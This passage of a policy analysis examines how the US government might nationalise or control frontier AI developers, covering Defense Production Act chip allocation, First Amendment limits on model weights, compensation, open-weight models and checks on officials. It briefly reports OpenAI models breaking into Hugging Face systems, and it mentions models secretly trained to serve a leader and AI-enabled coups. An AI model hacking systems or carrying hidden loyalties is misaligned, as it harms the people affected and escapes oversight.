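Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) suggests in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that the government might shut out other developers without passing a licensing law or nationalising them. If a national project used the Defense Production Act (DPA) to claim most of the computing power that frontier training needs, nobody else could carry out a frontier run, which would be a "de-facto ban". Hastings-Woodhouse makes this argument in a footnote and warns that the feasibility of this approach is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

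A national project could shut out other developers by taking the chips they need to train frontier models. Taking enough of them would be very expensive, because the four largest technology companies planned to invest about six times as much in 2026 as a project on the Manhattan Project's scale could spend in a year. Officials could reduce the cost by reserving only the newest chips or the largest clusters, since training a frontier model is much harder on scattered older machines.

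The government could also try to restrict its competitors' chips without paying to use them, but the statute is a serious obstacle. Before the president controls the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, he must find that it is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government can't otherwise meet its defence needs without causing serious disruption and hardship in that market. He can therefore take chips because the military needs them, but it isn't clear that he can leave them idle just to keep them from a competitor.

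An administration might argue that preventing dangerous private training is itself a defence need, but it would then be using a law about supplying the military to regulate an industry, which is the kind of move the major questions doctrine discourages.

Controlling chips would also be difficult in practice. An order covering only new chips would let developers keep training on the chips they already had, perhaps for a year or two, until those fell too far behind. An order covering installed chips would disrupt the hospitals, banks and software companies that use the same machines to run existing models. To avoid that, officials would have to let companies serve customers while checking that they weren't secretly training large models.

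Allocation could plausibly keep competitors smaller than the project during an emergency and could make joining the project more attractive. It is unlikely to support a permanent ban, and when the power next comes up for renewal, Congress could forbid its use against other developers.

### Free speech

The best-known test of the restricted-data rules came in 1979, when the government sued to stop *The Progressive*, a political magazine, from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author, Howard Morland, had relied on public sources and interviews. A federal judge in Wisconsin blocked the article in March. In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter containing similar information, and the government dropped the case. The Supreme Court therefore never decided whether Congress can make information secret from the moment a private person discovers it.

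The government delayed the article by about six months but couldn't keep the information secret. It would probably have more trouble suppressing an AI research paper. Mark and Scher think that classifying such research would be a "classic prior restraint", a ban on speech before publication. Courts allow these only when publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm. Publishing a bomb design comes much closer to meeting that standard than publishing a more efficient training method, which would mostly help people build ordinary products.

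The law is less settled on whether computer code is protected expression. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, challenged rules that required a licence to publish his encryption program abroad. An appeals court ruled for him in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), treating source code, which programmers read and discuss, as protected expression. It did not extend that ruling to object code, which only machines are meant to read. The decision is no longer binding because the court withdrew it to rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules before the court could do so.

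Model weights look more like object code. In *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, Mark and Scher say they think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms but not weights. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) also treats weights mainly as instructions for machines. If this view is right, Congress could restrict the release of weights more easily than the publication of the research behind them. No higher court has settled the question, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which published Mark and Scher's analysis, calls it only a starting point (Mark, 2025).

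The government's legal position is much stronger against people who have agreed to secrecy. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's promise to submit his writing for review before publication. A national project could ask everyone who joined to make the same promise. Absorbing a developer would therefore give the government more control over what the developer's researchers disclose than trying to classify their work from outside.

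### Paying the companies that close

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 promised compensation for fissionable material and patents that the government took from private owners, but private owners had little of either. A law that stopped OpenAI or Anthropic from training new models would lead to far larger compensation claims. The companies could keep selling their existing models, which would help the government argue that it had regulated their business rather than taken it, but that argument would weaken as the models became obsolete.

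Congress could reduce the risk by giving developers several years' notice or by offering to buy their data centres. It could also issue short-term licences from the start, because a company with a one-year licence would find it harder to claim it had expected to train models indefinitely. Mark and Scher advise regulators to say exactly when a developer gains a legal entitlement to build a model, because taking away an existing entitlement requires fairer procedures than refusing a new application.

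### Foreign developers and open-weight models

None of these American laws would close a laboratory in China or France. Barnett and Scher suggest offering other countries access to resources and AI capabilities if they join, or threatening sanctions if they don't. Either might work on an ally that depends on American chips. China is trying to make its own chips, and it probably wouldn't stop just because the US government had created a monopoly at home. If a national project kept its best models from American businesses, some businesses would probably switch to foreign models unless Congress banned those too.

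Open-weight models are harder still to exclude, because their developers publish the weights for anyone to download and the government can't recall the downloaded copies. Export rules don't help much. The Biden administration's January 2025 controls exempted published weights, as *The Open Weight Paradox* explains, and the Trump administration abandoned those controls that May. *The Once and Future Fable 5* cites AI researcher Yo Shavit's point that a ban would need China's cooperation to stop the dangerous uses. Without that cooperation, it would mainly burden law-abiding American users.

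How much this matters depends on how far open models trail the best models. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that they lagged by about three months on average. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models, which include many of the leading open ones, lagged the American frontier by about seven months on average. Both estimates are old by AI standards, and an average can hide a larger gap in particular skills such as hacking. But if the lag is still a matter of months, a national project couldn't keep any one level of capability to itself for long.

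The gap between the project and other developers might grow if the project stopped selling access to its models. Some developers train their systems partly on the answers of better ones. Anthropic accused Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, of using almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers for this purpose. Doing this would be much harder if the project had no public customers. But the project would lose the revenue from selling access, and foreign developers could still improve their models by other means.

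## Which route do analysts expect or favour, and why?

In most published forecasts, the government gains control over AI developers without buying them. Analysts disagree much more about whether it should. Analysts who expect a national project may want to shape it, speed it up or stop it. Barnett and Scher, for example, expect one and oppose it.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in June 2024 that the government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. In "The Project", part IV of *Situational Awareness*, he expected Washington to grow more worried around 2026 or 2027, after a frightening demonstration such as an AI system hacking critical infrastructure. Proof that Chinese spies had penetrated the AI companies might then persuade the government to start the project. He expected the companies to merge more or less voluntarily,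 Congress to spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site.

He thought this could happen fast. He pointed out that in March 2020 officials went from playing down Covid to shutting the country within weeks, and Congress appropriated more than a tenth of GDP. He expected the developers to work with the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, perhaps through a joint venture with the cloud companies, rather than be owned by the government. He also wanted the Senate to confirm the project's leaders, because Congress had known so little about the Manhattan Project.

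Aschenbrenner's technical forecasts have done better than his political ones. Dubach checked them in May 2026 in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* and found that most of those on technology and infrastructure had come true or looked on track. But the AI companies hadn't merged, Congress hadn't appropriated trillions, and the government had loosened export controls.

Some of the expected triggers have occurred since then. In July OpenAI's models broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Trump's choice of an intelligence chief to lead the Super Intelligence Force also fits the prediction that security officials would become more involved. But the Force's task is far smaller than building a trillion-dollar cluster. Its charter calls for ways to strengthen the federal response to AI incidents "under existing authorities", according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super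 Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*.

The warnings came roughly when he predicted, but the government's response has been much smaller than he expected. His forecast runs to 2028, so it is too early to call it wrong. His prediction about Congress looks least likely to come true, because private investors are already paying for the data centres and the two parties will share power until 2029.

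Industry leaders have made looser predictions. In March 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman said it might be better if AGI were a government project, but that this "doesn't seem super likely on the current trajectory", according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*. Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, disagreed. In June he said he had been warning other executives for six months that "we're going to be nationalized", Fortune reported. Karp expects the pressure to come from anger over lost jobs and from companies that refuse to work with the military, while Aschenbrenner expects it mainly from fear of the technology and of China.

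### Soft nationalisation

Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, of the research group Convergence Analysis, argued in 2024 that a sudden Manhattan Project for AI was unlikely. They expected officials to add controls one at a time as national security worries grew. They saw full nationalisation as a last resort, because it would meet enormous legal and political resistance and would remove the competition that had given the United States its lead. It would also be unnecessary if narrower controls gave officials what they wanted.

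They list 13 sets of "policy levers" in four groups. The management group ranges from government contracts to choosing executives. The operations group includes limits on training runs, customers, uses and computing power. The security group includes clearances for researchers and secrecy for their work, and the financial group includes taxes and shareholdings. The table shows how far the government had gone in using some of these levers by early December 2026.

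| Lever | Used on a frontier developer? |
|---|---|
| Contracts and joint research | Yes, through the Pentagon's 2025 agreements and the Genesis Mission |
| Government access before release | Yes, but developers volunteer |
| Limits on who may use a model | Yes, on Anthropic for part of June 2026 |
| Permanent government staff inside the company | No |
| Government approval of large training runs | No |
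| Compulsory clearances or travel limits for researchers | No general requirement |
| Government directors or executives | No |
| Shareholding | No, although OpenAI has discussed one |
| Special tax on developers | No, Senator Sanders's bill hasn't passed |

This record supports their claim that officials would reach for control before ownership. It gives less support to the idea of a steady climb. The administration lifted its controls on Anthropic within weeks, and in September it accepted a voluntary accord. It may also go back up the ladder. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has said the government would probably impose export controls again on a company that doesn't "cooperate", according to the Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*

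Cheng and Katzke also pictured officials responding to foreign threats or dangerous discoveries. But the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, one of the harshest measures so far, came out of a dispute over contract terms and isn't on their list either.

Their case against full nationalisation relies on the obstacles found in an ordinary industry, which is a weakness because a government that believed superintelligence was months away might find the money and pass the laws. They replied that even then, ownership would add little if officials already controlled the military uses that mattered to them. They also thought politicians would take several years to become that alarmed and would try lesser controls in the meantime.

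They did describe one full takeover, in an invented scenario set in 2035. A biotechnology start-up finds an AI method for designing viruses that could target particular ethnic groups, and the government buys the company and bans private research on the method. Such a purchase is more believable than buying OpenAI, partly because a start-up is cheaper and officials would mainly want to stop its work. The scenario is less relevant to a national project, where the government would need the work to continue.

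### How one route could turn into another

A government could start with an ordinary contract and end up in charge of an AI developer without planning to. This hypothetical example follows one company, starting in 2027.

1. **Contract.** The Pentagon hires the developer to train a model that finds flaws in military networks. Officials get a copy of the weights and a right to inspect the training. They need appropriated money but no new law.
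2. **Embedded officials.** After a security scare, the company agrees to let federal staff work permanently in its offices. Its consent makes a new law unnecessary. Congress would have to act if the company refused.
3. **Rated orders.** The embedded staff learn how much computing power goes to commercial customers, and the Pentagon uses the Defense Production Act (DPA) to put its own work first. Existing law allows this while the Act's temporary powers remain in force. An order for most of the company's chips could fail in court.
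4. **Shareholding.** The company loses customers and needs cash. The government offers to buy a fifth of it, with a board seat and a veto over releases. For a developer worth $1 trillion, that would cost $200 billion. Congress would have to appropriate the money and should authorise the purchase, because no existing law clearly does.
5. **Statute.** Congress lets a federal official set the company's training plan and buys out the remaining owners. Nothing short of a new law would do.

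Each step would give officials a reason to take the next, because they would depend more on the developer, know more about it and have more to lose if it acted independently. The process is most likely to stall between rated orders and a large shareholding, especially under a divided government, because moving from one to the other would require money and new authority.

An administration could try to get around that gap by accepting donated shares or relying on a doubtful reading of an old law, as it has with other companies. *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026) describes the federal government's existing shareholdings as bids for control that, unlike past bailouts, have no exit strategy.

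The government can also reverse these steps, as it did when Congress sold Conrail and opened atomic energy to private companies. In a real emergency, the government could skip several steps, as Aschenbrenner's comparison with Covid suggests.

### One project or several

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson conclude that merging the developers into a single project would probably do more harm than good, though they say repeatedly that they could be wrong.

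One argument for a single Western project is that developers would have less reason to cut corners on safety to beat one another. But rival teams inside the project might still compete, and regulation could slow a race between separate companies. Competition can also improve safety when companies inspect each other's systems or try to look more responsible than their rivals.

Centralisation could help or hurt the United States in its race with China. Pooling American chips might produce a longer lead, which the United States could later use for safety work. But China might centralise too, or try to slow the project by blockading Taiwan. Bureaucracy could also reduce the gain. A government that had justified the project as a race against China would find it politically hard to pause, even with a comfortable lead.

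A single project looks most attractive as a protection against theft, which is also Harris and Harris's main argument for a national one. Spies would have fewer systems to attack, and the project could afford better defences. Hadshar and Davidson accept this, but think a single project would also attract earlier and more serious attacks. The protection would therefore work better against terrorists and weaker states than against China, which has the skill to attack the project and would have an even stronger motive to do so. Hadshar and Davidson also see no reason in principle why the government couldn't secure several companies, though they admit they aren't security experts.

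Their decisive concern is concentration of power. Competing companies sell good models cheaply because they need customers, and a single project wouldn't have to. It would also work more closely with the White House, and few people outside it would have the expertise to check whether someone had secretly trained the system to serve a particular leader. The project's founders could require it to share its models or limit what it does, but its leaders could break those commitments more easily than a company could stop serving its customers.

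Their conclusion depends heavily on two of their assumptions. The first is that regulating a race among Western companies is fairly feasible. But by the end of November 2026, 11 weeks after Anthropic's Dario Amodei publicly called for such rules, Congress had passed none, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprinted Axios article. The second is that the chance of catastrophe from AI systems with the wrong goals is below 10%. Someone who thinks it is 50% might accept more concentrated power if a single project would slow the race.

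Their argument is against a monopoly, so it doesn't rule out every government project. A public developer that competed with private ones would preserve most of the rivalry. They even suggest a limited central project that would do only the initial training and safety tests, then share models slightly behind the frontier with several companies.

They also reject the claim that the industry will end up with one developer anyway. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two developers can split the market and both make money. One developer might still pull ahead by automating its research. To limit that lead, the government could require that developer to sell its rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one.

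### The case for and against government control

Aschenbrenner supports the government-led project he predicts, but without much enthusiasm. He thinks start-ups can't defend themselves against Chinese intelligence and private chief executives shouldn't command what may become the most powerful weapon in the world. He doubts that ordinary regulation could keep up once AI systems were improving every week. He also wants the government to begin early, because securing the developers and training officials would take a couple of years.

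Barnett and Scher agree that AI is dangerous enough to justify drastic action, and they object to a US project that races for dominance because of that danger. They rate such a project as high risk for loss of control, war and lasting authoritarian rule, and low risk only for misuse. They rate today's light regulation as high risk for loss of control and misuse, but medium for war and authoritarian rule. On their ratings, a national project would make terrorism less likely and a confrontation with China more likely, but would not reduce the risk of loss of control, which they fear most.

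These are judgments about a project that is racing to develop AI. A project that the government took over to slow development would look quite different. Barnett and Scher note that having fewer developers would make a halt easier to organise.

In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer argues that nobody knows in advance which technical approaches will work, so competing firms need to find out. If the government owned part of the industry, officials would have to choose which companies and methods to support. He expects them to favour companies with political connections and hold back newcomers with procedure. He rejects government shareholdings as well as outright ownership, and prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

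Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026) makes a related point about Facebook, which politicians treated as a permanent public square before teenagers drifted away. This is a good warning against nationalising a company just because it looks unbeatable today. It is less useful for a model that can hack into power stations, which would be dangerous even if its developer lost market share. Thierer's general rules might deal with such a model, but only if they let someone stop its release, which is already a fair amount of government control.

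Spencer Ackerman, a left-wing national security journalist, wants the government to take over the AI companies. His October column, *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026), compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs. When readers thought he wanted a bailout, he explained that the owners should get nothing. *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) calls the takeover a question of sovereignty and names the Defense Production Act (DPA) as the legal tool for it.

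The means he proposes won't work, because the Fifth Amendment requires compensation for seized property and the Defense Production Act hasn't authorised seizures since 1953. He is also unfair to Anthropic when he says its draft bill would permit a model to kill up to 50 people. That number is a threshold for blocking a release, and setting one doesn't permit harm below it.

But his question about sovereignty is serious, and people with very different politics also ask it. The Cairo Review argued that the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was really about who decides which uses of AI are acceptable. Schneier and Sanders would nationalise the developers only after a market collapse, while Ackerman would do so without waiting for one.

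### Do developers want the state's protection?

In September, Karp said on CNBC that OpenAI and Anthropic now talk so much about government because they want the state to take over their legal liabilities, such as copyright claims, and to steady their finances as cheaper open-weight models take their business. Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech’s worst nightmare* (2026) reported the claim and noted that neither Amodei nor Altman had mentioned nationalisation.

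Government control could protect AI developers from some copyright suits. Under 28 U.S.C. 1498, when a government-controlled corporation or an authorised contractor infringes a copyright, the copyright owner must sue the United States, not the infringer. The statute probably wouldn't end claims over models the companies have already trained.

Their own proposals look different, though. On 30 November Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators inside the companies, and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help develop the next one. He would let the government block training as well as releases. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, lists his principles and doesn't mention protection from lawsuits. The same day, OpenAI's leaders suggested a shared limit on how far AI may surpass people, which developers could raise only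 after proving their safeguards.

These requests could still serve the companies' interests. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large developers can absorb compliance costs that small ones can't. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute says he thinks the safety concerns are mostly sincere, but that the companies are "definitely vulnerable" to cheaper rivals. Amodei also sought narrow legal protection when he asked for an antitrust waiver in September.

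The evidence that AI companies want government money is weaker. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief spoke of a government "backstop" for financing chips, but she soon said that OpenAI wasn't seeking one. Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy* treats her original remark as preparation for a rescue.

Altman, who favours public shareholdings, told Senator Sanders that he couldn't support a 50% stake, according to the Associated Press' *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are All Talking* (2026). NetChoice, a technology trade group, calls government stakes in developers a "Trojan horse for partial nationalization". Karp is probably right that developers want rules they can accept and, in some cases, a friendlier government, but they haven't asked the government to take charge of them.

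### Who could restrain the people in charge

Each route leaves different people able to stop an official who misuses the project.

| Route | Congress | Courts | Inspectors general | Shareholders | Rival firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure or rated orders | Can refuse money or let powers lapse | Strong, if the company sues | Can examine the agency's actions | Keep their shares but lose some say | Remain |
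| Government-owned developer | Sets its powers, and usually its budget | Hear claims from former owners and users | Can examine the whole body, if the law provides one | None, after a full purchase | Remain, unless a law excludes them |
| Partnership | Funds and reviews the contracts | Mostly contract disputes | Can examine the agency's side and its contracts | Remain | Remain, but may fall behind |
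| Informal pressure | May not know about it | Weak, because companies rarely sue | May find few records | Remain | Remain, under the same pressure |

Informal pressure has the fewest public checks, although it sounds the mildest. The Cato Institute objects that the current system lets the executive punish a developer without following a specific statute or publishing its reasons.

Inspectors general look for waste and abuse inside federal agencies. They can demand documents and report to Congress, but they can't order an agency to stop. The president can also dismiss them. Trump removed about 17 in January 2025 without giving Congress the notice the law requires. A judge found the removals unlawful but declined to reinstate the eight who had sued. An inspector general's office would also need AI specialists to understand the models a project had trained, though it could audit the project's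 invoices without them.

Shareholders protect the value of their investment, which isn't the same as protecting the public. They might resist a president who wanted a model for spying on Americans, if customers would leave over it, but they might also resist a regulator who wanted to delay a dangerous release.

Rival firms may be the hardest check to replace, because their researchers can recognise a false claim about a model and their products give people an alternative. An exclusive project would remove both safeguards. Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop its leaders from ignoring Congress and the courts once they had enough power.

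Aschenbrenner answers that the American military could already seize the country but is held back by laws, customs and generals who would refuse an illegal order. That protection, however, depends on leaders needing other people's cooperation. In a footnote, Aschenbrenner warns that a chief executive with superintelligence could stage a coup without the company's staff, because AI would have replaced most of them. For the same reason, a president in charge of such a system might not need the generals' cooperation.
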